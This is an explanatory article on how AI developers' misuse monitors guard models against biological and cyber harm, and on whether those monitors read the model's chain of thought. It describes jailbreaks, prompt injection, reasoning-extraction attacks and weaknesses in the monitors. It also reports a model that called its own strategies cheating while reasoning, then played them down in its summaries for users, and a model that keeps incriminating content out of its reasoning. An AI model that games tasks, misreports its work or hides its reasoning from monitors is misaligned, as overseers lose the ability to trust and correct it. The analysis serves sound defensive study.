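# Misuse monitors that use a model's reasoning: how deployed safeguards against biological and cyber harm work, and how they compare with output filters

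## What misuse monitors are and why they are used

A misuse monitor is an automatic system that inspects the traffic to and from an AI model for users' attempts to cause harm. It can block an answer, pass the request to a weaker model, or flag the account for review. AI companies put these monitors around their strongest models mainly because of the danger of biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. The model that the monitor guards, which answers the user, is called the served model. Some monitors are small classifiers that quickly return a score, while others are language models that reason through a written policy before reaching a verdict.

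### Why refusal training does not settle it

A virologist working on a vaccine could ask why a virus will not grow in the laboratory, and so could someone planning an attack. The correct answer is the same for both. Knowledge or help that serves both legitimate work and attacks is called "dual use", and it is common in computer security. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, lists penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), vulnerability research and malware analysis as vital defensive work whose techniques can also enable real harm.

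The obvious safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers show it examples of good refusals and reward it for answers that human raters prefer. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, says that this training changes the model's behaviour but doesn't remove the underlying capability, and that adversarial prompts ("jailbreaks") can get past it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports test results for ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. With training alone, the model responded safely to 87.9% of hard prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and to 96.9% of a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic.

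Training has improved a great deal since then. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts in a fixed set of jailbreaks, and 91.5% of the cyber ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8% and 59.0%, but attacker models had written those prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so the gap overstates Astra's improvement. Even a refusal rate above 90% offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt were independent, a model that refuses 91.5% of the time would refuse all ten of ten attempts only about 41% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure is a rough guide at best.

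Even perfect training would deny the virologist detailed help. OpenAI's biology policy has a category for high-risk dual use, which covers any help that meaningfully advances the design, modification, propagation or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent and expressly includes vaccine and drug research. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a commentary by Teran for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the policy as a traffic light in which weapons requests are red, basic science is green, and yellow requests get only general answers. The virologist's and the attacker's requests are both yellow, so the model withholds detailed help from both.

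Within a single exchange, a monitor reading the same conversation seems to have no better way than the model of telling the two apart. But it provides a second chance to catch an answer that training failed to prevent, and it allows different rules for different users. Its verdicts can also be combined over an account's history, which may show a pattern that no single message reveals.

### The layers around a model

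OpenAI's first safeguard for ChatGPT agent is training the model to refuse harmful requests. The second is a monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a reasoning model then judges them. A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Its chain of thought is the text it writes for itself before and between its visible answers and actions. The third safeguard is account enforcement, in which automated systems and human experts review suspicious conversations, ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. OpenAI also planned a trusted access programme that would give vetted users a less restricted version of the model while still blocking help with weapons.

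Trusted access does more than any other layer to distinguish the virologist from the attacker, because it uses facts from outside the conversation, such as the user's institution and its security controls. In OpenAI's test of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that someone could attack a given flaw), Astra completes 2.4% of requests under its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for vetted defenders. Anthropic sells the two versions under separate names. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and only trusted users get Mythos.

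When a monitor flags a request, the system can send it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that route high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber skills. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 likewise passes certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model. The user still gets an answer, so a mistaken flag is less disruptive than a refusal would be.

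Layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If training and a monitor each miss one harmful exchange in ten, and the misses are unrelated, one in a hundred gets through both. If the same trick defeats both, one in ten still gets through. The Frontier Model Forum's main argument for combining safeguards is that their failures can be uncorrelated, and OpenAI says it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Neither source gives a figure for how independent the layers are.

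Account enforcement assumes that serious misuse takes time. OpenAI expects that anyone building a biological weapon with a model's help would have to probe it persistently over weeks or months, which leaves time to notice and ban them. On this view, one leaked answer is tolerable. The ChatGPT agent system card sets out this expectation but also reports some evidence against it. Two virologists from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested the agent for about ten hours and found that a user could combine background, experimental design and protocols in a single interaction more effectively than with earlier models. As models can do more in one sitting, the defence depends more on blocking in real time. In 2026 OpenAI still called the need for repeated, tailored help a hypothesis.

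### When the safeguards become mandatory

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists the capabilities that the company tracks for their potential to cause severe harm, including those in biology and cybersecurity. It sets two capability thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at High could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a model at Critical could open unprecedented ones. A model that reaches High needs special safeguards before release.

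In biology, a model is rated High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The Critical level concerns an expert trying to develop a novel pathogen. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attacks from scaling, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

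ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI had asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that had its refusals removed. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average, but also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

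In February 2026, OpenAI also began treating a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for cybersecurity, again on suspicion. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had reported that scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard hacking contest, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. GPT-5.3-Codex was then the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber evaluations. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for High, so it could no longer rule High out.

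OpenAI's Astra model reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities within the year. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out that level for Astra, and *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed it on September 1. By then, in expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both.

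Anthropic has a comparable standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it first applied in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

### Recall, precision and false positives

Three ratios describe how well a monitor sorts harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Take an invented monitor that checks 10,000 exchanges, of which 100 are truly harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
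| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it wrongly flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. More than two thirds of the monitor's flags are therefore wrong, even though it flags only one in fifty harmless exchanges.

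The reason is that harmless exchanges are so much more common. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for the share of traffic that is harmful. Then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If only 10 of the 10,000 exchanges are harmful, the same monitor catches 9 and wrongly flags about 200, so its precision falls to roughly 4%. This makes published precision figures hard to interpret, because OpenAI tests its reasoning monitor on deliberately hard examples, including jailbreaks that fooled an earlier version and borderline dual-use cases. Precision on that mix does not carry over to ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are presumably far rarer but most harmless ones are also far easier to recognise.

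A developer can usually raise recall by flagging on weaker suspicion, but this also causes more false alarms. OpenAI chooses high recall for its misuse monitors and accepts that they will sometimes block safe uses.

### Three meanings of "reasoning-aware"

A "reasoning-aware" monitor may be a reasoning monitor or a reasoning-reading monitor. A reasoning monitor is a reasoning model that works through a written policy before it judges, and the term doesn't specify which text it receives. A reasoning-reading monitor receives the served model's chain of thought as an input, and could be a plain classifier that does no reasoning of its own. An activation probe can monitor a model's reasoning without reading any text. It is a small classifier that takes in the served model's internal numerical states while the model is working.

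GPT-6 Astra runs with all of these at once. Its misuse monitor includes a "safety reasoner" that places a response in the company's threat taxonomy. For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers monitor the model's internal states and pause the output when the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming. A separate system reads the chain of thought, together with the model's actions and the conversation, but OpenAI built it to catch misalignment, meaning harmful things the model does on its own initiative, such as transferring sensitive data it was not authorised to access. The fact that OpenAI deploys Astra with chain-of-thought monitoring therefore does not show that the bioweapons monitor reads the chain of thought.

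A reasoning monitor also writes a chain of thought, which can be confused with that of the model it monitors. When OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, see "the chains of thoughts of our reasoning monitors", the text came from the monitors, not from ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. This is a problem for a monitor that depends on the served model's reasoning, but it doesn't directly affect a reasoning monitor that receives only the finished answer. Such a monitor has the same inputs as an output-only filter, which is a classifier that judges the answer, with or without the prompt, but never the chain of thought.

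These designs can be compared on coverage, false alarms, delay and the computing power they need. Coverage means how much of the harmful use a design catches and which parts of the traffic it runs on. False alarms fall mostly on people like the virologist. Running a second model beside the first takes extra computing power, and a monitor that must stop an answer before the user sees it delays the answer while it runs. OpenAI avoids this delay in Astra's misalignment monitoring by running the monitor alongside the agent's work, but concedes that harmful actions can then occur before the monitor intervenes.

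## What the monitors are documented to read

### The inspection points in one turn

Suppose the virologist asks ChatGPT agent why a virus will not grow and tells it to search the literature. After receiving this message, the model writes its chain of thought, calls tools such as a web browser and reads the results, often repeating these steps many times. Meanwhile, the user sees a summary of the reasoning and the agent's actions, and gets an answer at the end. A monitor could inspect the text at any of these points. Inspecting it later provides more information about what the user will receive but leaves less opportunity to prevent harm.

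A monitor that reads only the user's message can detect the topic, the stated purpose and any obvious jailbreak, and it can stop the turn before the served model generates anything. But the message doesn't show how the model will respond. OpenAI trains its GPT-5 models to give "safe completions", which often answer a risky question in general terms instead of refusing it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), this is because a model can often answer a dual-use request safely at a high level, while a detailed answer can be dangerous. A monitor that blocked requests based on the message alone would therefore prevent many harmless answers.

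The chain of thought, which comes next, can show how the model has understood the request, what it plans to look up and whether it has noticed anything suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, it can also contain information that the final answer leaves out, and users normally see only a summary of it. Before the first tool call, nothing has reached the user and the model has not acted, so a monitor could still block any answer or action.

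However, any intent that appears in a chain of thought is the model's, not the user's. If a user lies convincingly about working on a vaccine, the model's reasoning will be about helping with a vaccine. A chain of thought is more direct evidence of misalignment, which concerns the model's own intent. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model often described its strategies as cheating while reasoning, then played them down or left them out when it summarised its work for the user.

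An agent can do harm through tool calls before it answers the user. Blocking the final answer does not undo the damage from a command run against someone else's server, so a monitor has to act before the call goes out. Search queries and commands may also show what the work is for when the opening request does not. OpenAI argues that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If so, most of the evidence about an attack is probably in the tool calls.

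A monitor can inspect what a tool returns separately from the call to the tool. A web page may contain dangerous detail or a prompt injection, which is instructions planted by a third party to hijack the agent. A monitor that reads the page before the model does could block either. One that reads only the call can identify the page the agent opened but would not have access to its contents. Some protection at this point doesn't require a monitor. At launch, OpenAI restricted the network requests that ChatGPT agent could make from its terminal, largely to downloading images and certain datasets.

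The visible summary is a poorer source for monitors than the full reasoning. In the UK institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that used the model's reasoning remained effective, especially when they had the raw text instead of a summary. But users read the summary, so it needs checking too. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI says that disallowed biological information could briefly appear in a summary, or elsewhere in the agent's visible activity, even if the system then blocks the final answer. The company considers the risk limited because it doubts that a summary would contain enough detail to act on, but it gives no measurement. The GPT-5 card, published three weeks later, has a very similar list of remaining risks but omits this one without explanation.

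A monitor that reads the final answer checks exactly the text the user would receive. It can withhold that text, but it can't undo a command the model has run or take back a summary the user has seen. When developers use GPT-5 through the API, the interface for building OpenAI's models into other products, OpenAI may hold back all output to a flagged user until the monitor has finished. In other cases, it runs the monitor while the model is writing and interrupts if the monitor finds something harmful, but the user may already have read the beginning of the answer.

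### What OpenAI listed in 2025

OpenAI describes its misuse monitor's input most specifically in one sentence of the ChatGPT agent card. The two-stage system works at several phases of each turn and scans "user messages, external tool calls, and the final model output". The GPT-5 card repeats that sentence word for word for the two reasoning models the monitor covers. OpenAI reused the ChatGPT agent monitor for GPT-5 without retesting it, so the GPT-5 card is not independent evidence of what the monitor reads.

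The list includes neither the chain of thought nor the visible summary. However, OpenAI does not say that the monitors read only the listed items, and "external tool calls" could mean the calls alone or the calls with their results.

The omission is still some evidence that the biology monitor did not read the model's reasoning, because the same document describes another monitor that did. To study deception, OpenAI ran this separate monitor over the chains of thought in a large set of conversations resembling real traffic. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older o3 model and 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking. So OpenAI had a working monitor that read the served model's reasoning by August 2025, and one would expect the document to mention it if the biology monitor did the same.

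That is an argument from silence, and the silence may be deliberate. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapters of both cards as public summaries of an internal report, from which it removed details that might help attackers. Exactly what a monitor reads could well be one of those details.

The monitor's task, deciding whether the user may see a response, fits the published list. Since users don't normally see the raw chain of thought, it would not need to pass that check. This inference is weaker if attackers can extract the hidden text. In an internal test, automated attackers trying to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards. OpenAI reports 0.2% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated safeguards. Recovered reasoning would presumably have to appear in a later answer, which a monitor on the final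 output could block.

### FAR.AI's remark about monitoring reasoning

One passage in the ChatGPT agent card, however, suggests that the monitors read the model's reasoning. FAR.AI, an outside tester, spent 40 hours over two weeks on the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of defence but not all. The card says the safety mechanisms "rely heavily on monitoring during the reasoning and tool-use process", which makes this monitoring a potential single point of failure. It adds that monitoring the reasoning as well as the final output is more robust, because the monitor can take the model's intent into account. Neither statement is presented as a direct quotation from FAR.AI, but both appear in a paragraph about its findings, so they are most likely OpenAI's paraphrase of FAR.AI's conclusions.

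Taken literally, the passage means that some monitor read the chain of thought. The published list would then be incomplete, because OpenAI either left out one of the biology monitor's inputs or ran another monitor alongside that monitor. A problem with this reading is that OpenAI would have omitted a major input from the sentence that lists the inputs.

FAR.AI may instead have tested a different version, as OpenAI doesn't specify which version FAR.AI had. The 16 people OpenAI recruited, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety, worked with a pre-release agent and early versions of the protections. The UK institute began by testing o3 with an earlier set of safeguards.

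Alternatively, "during the reasoning and tool-use process" may describe when the monitor ran rather than what it read. Scanning a tool call halfway through a turn is monitoring during the process, and a search query reveals something about what the model is trying to do. This reading would reconcile the remark about a single point of failure with the list, but it fits less well with the next sentence, which is about monitoring the reasoning itself.

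"Reasoning" might also mean the visible summary, which an outside tester can see. Or someone may have confused a monitor that reasons with one that reads reasoning, since the names are similar, but that alone would not explain the point about the model's intent. The card doesn't contain enough information to determine which explanation is right.

The leak through visible summaries shows that the safeguards didn't reliably hold summaries back, but it doesn't show whether the monitor read the reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning in parallel would still have allowed the leak if it finished after the summary was on the screen. So would one that could block only final answers.

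FAR.AI's warning about a single point of failure matters whichever explanation is right, because one trick may defeat all three checks if the same monitor checks the user's message, the tool calls and the answer. FAR.AI still judged ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

FAR.AI did testing again for GPT-5, spending 80 hours on the API version. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports that FAR.AI considered the "generation monitor" and the model's own refusals an improvement on earlier systems. The card's account of FAR.AI's work no longer mentions monitoring the reasoning.

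### The misuse monitor in the 2026 cards

By July 2026, when GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI's misuse monitor covered cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry, but OpenAI described it less precisely. Instead of listing three inputs, OpenAI wrote that the system monitors "relevant prompts and generations" and "scans messages in the conversation". It used the same wording in the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026.

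The words "generations" and "messages" don't show whether the monitor reads the chain of thought. A reasoning model generates both its chain of thought and its answer, so "generations" could cover both. "Messages" looks more restrictive, but OpenAI has used the word to include reasoning. In April 2026, OpenAI added a section to the GPT-5 card on how well monitors can infer a model's behaviour. It compares monitors that are given only the chain of thought, only actions and outputs, or "all messages", defined as all tokens (words or parts of words) that the agent generates. That definition comes from a research comparison, and OpenAI may well have meant something narrower when describing its safeguards, but the word doesn't prove that the monitor leaves the reasoning out.

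For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports the monitor's recall on prompts and on generations, with no separate figure for reasoning. This is another hint that the monitor checks only prompts and final outputs, unless "generation" again includes both the reasoning and the final output.

The type of model also doesn't show whether the monitor reads the reasoning of the model it monitors. OpenAI calls the safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of its models that anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as reasoning models that label content according to a policy the developer supplies. Such a model can label any text it is given, including an answer, a log of tool calls or another model's chain of thought. When the UK institute and four private testing organisations attacked the GPT-5.6 safeguards, the chain of thought OpenAI showed them was again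 the monitor's own.

Activation classifiers, which OpenAI introduced for GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, need no text. They work "during inference", meaning while the model is writing its chain of thought and its answer, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether they are active in both phases. They pause the text streaming to the user, which suggests a focus on the answer. But they also help the first stage decide whether a conversation is about biology or cybersecurity, and the reasoning might matter for that decision before the answer begins.

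OpenAI has also "expanded the context" of its monitoring for Astra users it considers high-risk in cybersecurity. This probably means that the monitor gets more of a user's history, since OpenAI's September 1 announcement lists better handling of context across conversations among its improvements. The added context could in principle also include the chain of thought.

### The monitor that does read the chain of thought

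OpenAI is far more explicit that Astra's misalignment monitor reads the chain of thought than that its misuse monitor does. The Astra card describes the misalignment monitor, then introduces the misuse monitor as running "in addition to" it. The September 1 announcement also separates the two. It lists the model's refusals, safety classifiers and later detection of abusive accounts as safeguards against cyber abuse, and mentions checking the model's reasoning only under alignment and monitoring.

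The misalignment monitor looks for an agent that departs from the user's instructions. An agent that helps with an attack at the user's request is following those instructions, so this monitor can't simply replace a misuse monitor that reads reasoning. It might still detect some misuse, such as unauthorised access to data.

Misalignment monitoring also covers less of the traffic than the misuse system, whose first stage applies to all of Astra's conversations. According to OpenAI's safety overview of September 3, misalignment monitoring covers "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment. The Astra card adds an exception for the Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some developers use the newer Responses API to send stand-alone requests with no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can raise an alert about one of these requests,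 but it can't connect them into a complete record of the agent's work or pause the conversation automatically.

The response to a detection also depends on the product. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users may be able to review the agent's actions and decide whether to resume. In the API, the task stops, and OpenAI says the user cannot resume the conversation.

OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring in the autumn. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes OpenAI's monitoring of frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings. It defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. Its example is a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat, which is again misalignment rather than misuse by a person.

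OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) had come out the day before. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it expanded misalignment monitoring "alongside these misuse protections". So OpenAI still treated the two as separate in November, but the distinction alone doesn't show what the misuse monitor reads.

On this evidence, OpenAI's 2025 misuse monitor read at least messages, tool calls and answers. It is unclear whether it also reads the chain of thought of the model it monitors, so its published accuracy can't be attributed to reading that chain of thought.

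| System | Date | What it reads | How explicit OpenAI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, biology misuse monitor | July 2025 | User messages, external tool calls, final output | Lists the inputs without the chain of thought; the FAR.AI passage suggests that some monitor read it |
| GPT-5 reasoning models, same monitor | August 2025 | The same three inputs | Repeats the list |
| GPT-5 and o3, deception study | August 2025 | Chain of thought | Explicit, but this was research and not a misuse safeguard |
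| GPT-5.6, misuse monitor | July 2026 | Prompts, generations and "messages"; also internal activations for Sol and Terra | Explicit about activations; wording on text could include or exclude the chain of thought |
| GPT-6 Astra, misuse monitor | September 2026 | Prompts, generations, "messages" and internal activations | Same wording as for GPT-5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, misalignment monitor | September 2026 | Chain of thought, actions, conversation inputs and outputs | Explicit, with exceptions by product |
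| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Misuse monitor's inputs not established | Names misuse protections and misalignment monitoring separately |

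## The two-stage monitor for biology

OpenAI was running a reasoning monitor for biology three months before it released ChatGPT agent. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a monitor that could block answers from o3 and o4-mini, the two reasoning models OpenAI launched in April 2025. The Preparedness Framework didn't require this safeguard, because neither model had reached the High level. But OpenAI's tests suggested that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and it expected them to reach that point soon.

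OpenAI tested the monitor on conversations from a red-teaming campaign, in which testers act as attackers. In about 1,000 hours, the testers flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI simulated the monitor's blocking decisions on those conversations and found that the monitor missed four, a recall of 98.7%.

With so few misses, the figure is uncertain, and the result is consistent with a true recall of about 96.7% to 99.6%. A bigger problem is that nobody in the test was trying to get past the monitor. An attacker can reword a blocked request and try again, or keep using a gap once they find one. OpenAI acknowledges that its simulation leaves out such adaptive attacks, and it relied on additional human monitoring to deal with them. The test also contained only unsafe conversations, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

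### From question to verdict

OpenAI ran a two-stage monitor on all ChatGPT agent traffic. A fast topical classifier first checked whether a conversation was about biology, without judging whether it was harmful, and sent biology conversations on to a reasoning monitor. The classifier would send on the virologist's question about why a virus will not grow and a pupil's homework about cell division, but not a question about a tax return.

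The reasoning monitor then classifies the agent's response under OpenAI's biological threat taxonomy, if any category applies. The category determines whether the user may see the response.

| Category | What it covers | Likely result for an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help tied to real weapons work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | Block |
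| High-risk dual use | Help that meaningfully advances work on a self-replicating biological agent, including work on vaccines and drugs | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations and overviews that would not directly enable someone to do experiments or obtain materials | Release |

The last column is partly an inference. OpenAI tested how well the reasoning monitor separates weaponization and "uplifting" dual-use content from all other biology, which implies that the monitor blocks those two categories.

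Whether a dual-use response counts as high-risk or low-risk depends mostly on how much practical help it gives, so two answers to the same question can be classified differently. If the agent explains in general terms why viruses sometimes fail to grow, the virologist gets the answer. If it works through the virologist's own procedure and suggests specific changes, the monitor should block it, even if the virologist is honest. The monitor also runs on the user's messages and on tool calls, but it classifies only the agent's response under the taxonomy.

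OpenAI derived the categories from a threat model with two main pathways. In one, a novice uses the model to acquire or make a known biological threat. In the other, an expert uses it to create, modify or deploy one. OpenAI and outside specialists mapped the stages an attacker might go through to obtain or modify a known respiratory virus, and looked for critical steps. A step is critical if failing at it would stop or seriously delay an attacker, if several kinds of attacker would commonly take it, and if AI could help a great deal with it.

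The same taxonomy guides the served model's training, the monitor's verdicts and the selection of accounts for human review. This keeps the layers consistent, but a gap in the taxonomy can affect all three. If it leaves out a dangerous kind of help, the model has not learned to refuse it, the monitor has no category for it, and reviewers may never see the accounts that request it. OpenAI lists incomplete policy coverage among the weaknesses attackers might try to exploit.

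If the topical classifier fails to recognise a conversation as biology, the reasoning monitor never checks it. Wrongly escalating the tax question matters much less, because the reasoning monitor presumably releases the answer after an unnecessary check. OpenAI therefore set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content and accepted the extra escalations.

### Judging a response against a written policy

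OpenAI has not published the policy text behind its biology monitor, but its downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard models show how the method works. They take a policy and a piece of text, reason about how the policy applies, and return a label. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the developer can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort and read the whole chain of thought.

In an invented example, the policy consists of the three biology categories and the text is the agent's detailed answer to the virologist. The model might reason that the answer concerns a self-replicating biological agent and recommends specific procedural changes that would help the virus grow. It might then identify that the work is for a vaccine, check the policy, and find that high-risk dual use expressly includes vaccines. It would return that label, and the surrounding system would block the answer.

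An ordinary classifier learns from examples that people have labelled according to a policy, so changing the policy generally requires new labels and new training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes the policy as input, the developer can edit the policy's text instead. This is useful in biology, where a newly found jailbreak may expose a gap in the policy. When someone reports a jailbreak of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI may update the policy as part of the fix.

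OpenAI tested the method by giving the models several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every label was right.

| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the policy training | 32.1% |

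These scores understate how accurate the models are on each policy. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of six policies, with unrelated errors, would get all six right only 53% of the time. The differences between models are more informative. Training a model specifically to apply policies added 11 to 14 percentage points and brought two fairly small models slightly above gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI calls surprising.

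The advantage was smaller on two public tests of content moderation. OpenAI scored these with F1, a single number that is high only when precision and recall are both high. On a moderation set from 2022, the larger safeguard model scored 82.9% and gpt-5-thinking 79.8%. On ToxicChat, a set of user queries to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking scored higher, with 81.0% against the safeguard model's 79.3%. All of these tests cover general moderation, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard without additional biology data. The scores show that the method works reasonably well, but they are weak evidence of how accurate the biology monitor is.

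OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so reasoning through a policy isn't always more accurate than learning from examples. Reasoning is probably most useful where examples are scarce, and examples of real attempts to build biological weapons are presumably very scarce.

According to OpenAI, the monitor's written reasoning can contain hallucinations, including language that doesn't match the policy the model is supposed to apply. A reviewer who reads its explanation for a block can't assume that it states the rules correctly. The reasoning model is also slow and uses a lot of compute, so OpenAI uses faster classifiers to choose what it examines.

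### The accuracy figures of July 2025

OpenAI tested the two stages of the ChatGPT agent monitor separately, on different material:

| Stage | What it had to distinguish | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology from everything else | A mix resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization and uplifting dual use from other biology | Deliberately hard cases, labelled by biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

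OpenAI set the topical classifier's threshold to keep recall above 95%, so the recall figure partly reflects that choice. The labels are "synthetic", which probably means that another model produced them. If so, the 4% of misses are cases where the two models gave different labels, and some may not have been about biology at all. The precision figure means that about a quarter of the conversations sent to the reasoning monitor had nothing to do with biology. Because the test set resembled real traffic, this figure should hold in deployment better than the others.

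The reasoning monitor missed about one in six of the harmful items in its test, and about a third of its flags were wrong. The test combined borderline dual-use cases with jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier monitor. OpenAI does not report separate results for the two groups, although a missed jailbreak could be much more serious than a missed borderline case. Errors on borderline cases may also reflect a difficulty with the policy, because OpenAI says experts do not fully agree on where the boundaries for dual-use technology should be.

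It is tempting to combine the two recall figures. The system catches a harmful response only if the topical classifier escalates it and the reasoning monitor then flags it, so

combined recall = (share of harmful items escalated) × (share of escalated harmful items flagged).

Putting in the published figures gives 0.960 × 0.838, or about 0.80. On this calculation, one harmful response in five would get through.

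The multiplication assumes that the two stages' misses are unrelated. If both figures applied to the same set of harmful items, any dependence between the misses could change the result by only about four percentage points. The combined recall would be 83.8% if the reasoning monitor would also have missed every item the classifier missed, and 79.8% if the two stages never missed the same item.

The different test sets are a more serious problem, because neither figure measures what should go into the formula. The classifier's 96.0% is its recall on biology in general. Its recall on harmful biology could be higher, because a blunt request for help with a pathogen is easy to recognise as biology, or lower, because a skilled attacker may disguise the subject. The reasoning monitor's 83.8% applies to hard cases. It would probably do better on a careless attacker's plain requests, but it could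 do much worse against a new jailbreak. The monitor also runs at several points in each turn, so it may get more than one chance to catch the same exchange. The 80% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much misuse the system catches in practice, and the true share could be higher or lower. How often the monitor's flags would be right in real traffic is a separate question that depends on how rare harmful requests are.

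For similar reasons, the drop from 98.7% for the o3 monitor to 83.8% for ChatGPT agent's doesn't show that the monitor got worse. The ChatGPT agent test included an earlier monitor's failures, which makes scores on the two tests hard to compare. If OpenAI had built a test from only the four conversations that the o3 monitor missed, that monitor would have scored 0%, and an improved monitor that caught two of them would have scored 50%.

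The tests also differ in other ways. The o3 test measured whole conversations, which can give a monitor several chances to react, while OpenAI describes the later test as a set of prompts and generations. Red-teamers decided what was unsafe in the o3 test, and biology experts labelled the later one. OpenAI also published no precision figure for the o3 monitor, which leaves open the possibility that it reached its high recall by blocking a lot of harmless biology content.

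### What outside testers found

Accuracy on a fixed test set is weak evidence of how well a monitor handles attackers who adapt, so tests by people who could change their approach are important. The UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests. In four rounds, starting with the safeguards on o3, the institute attacked and OpenAI made repairs. OpenAI reports that the institute found a total of seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven before release and planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing.

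The 16 testers with biosafety-relevant doctorates made 179 submissions. They believed they had obtained something unsafe in 110 of them. They considered the other 69 safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent seemed too cautious. OpenAI scored submissions against rubrics, which are checklists of the information an attacker would need, and 16 submissions exceeded its internal risk thresholds. For each of these, it either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

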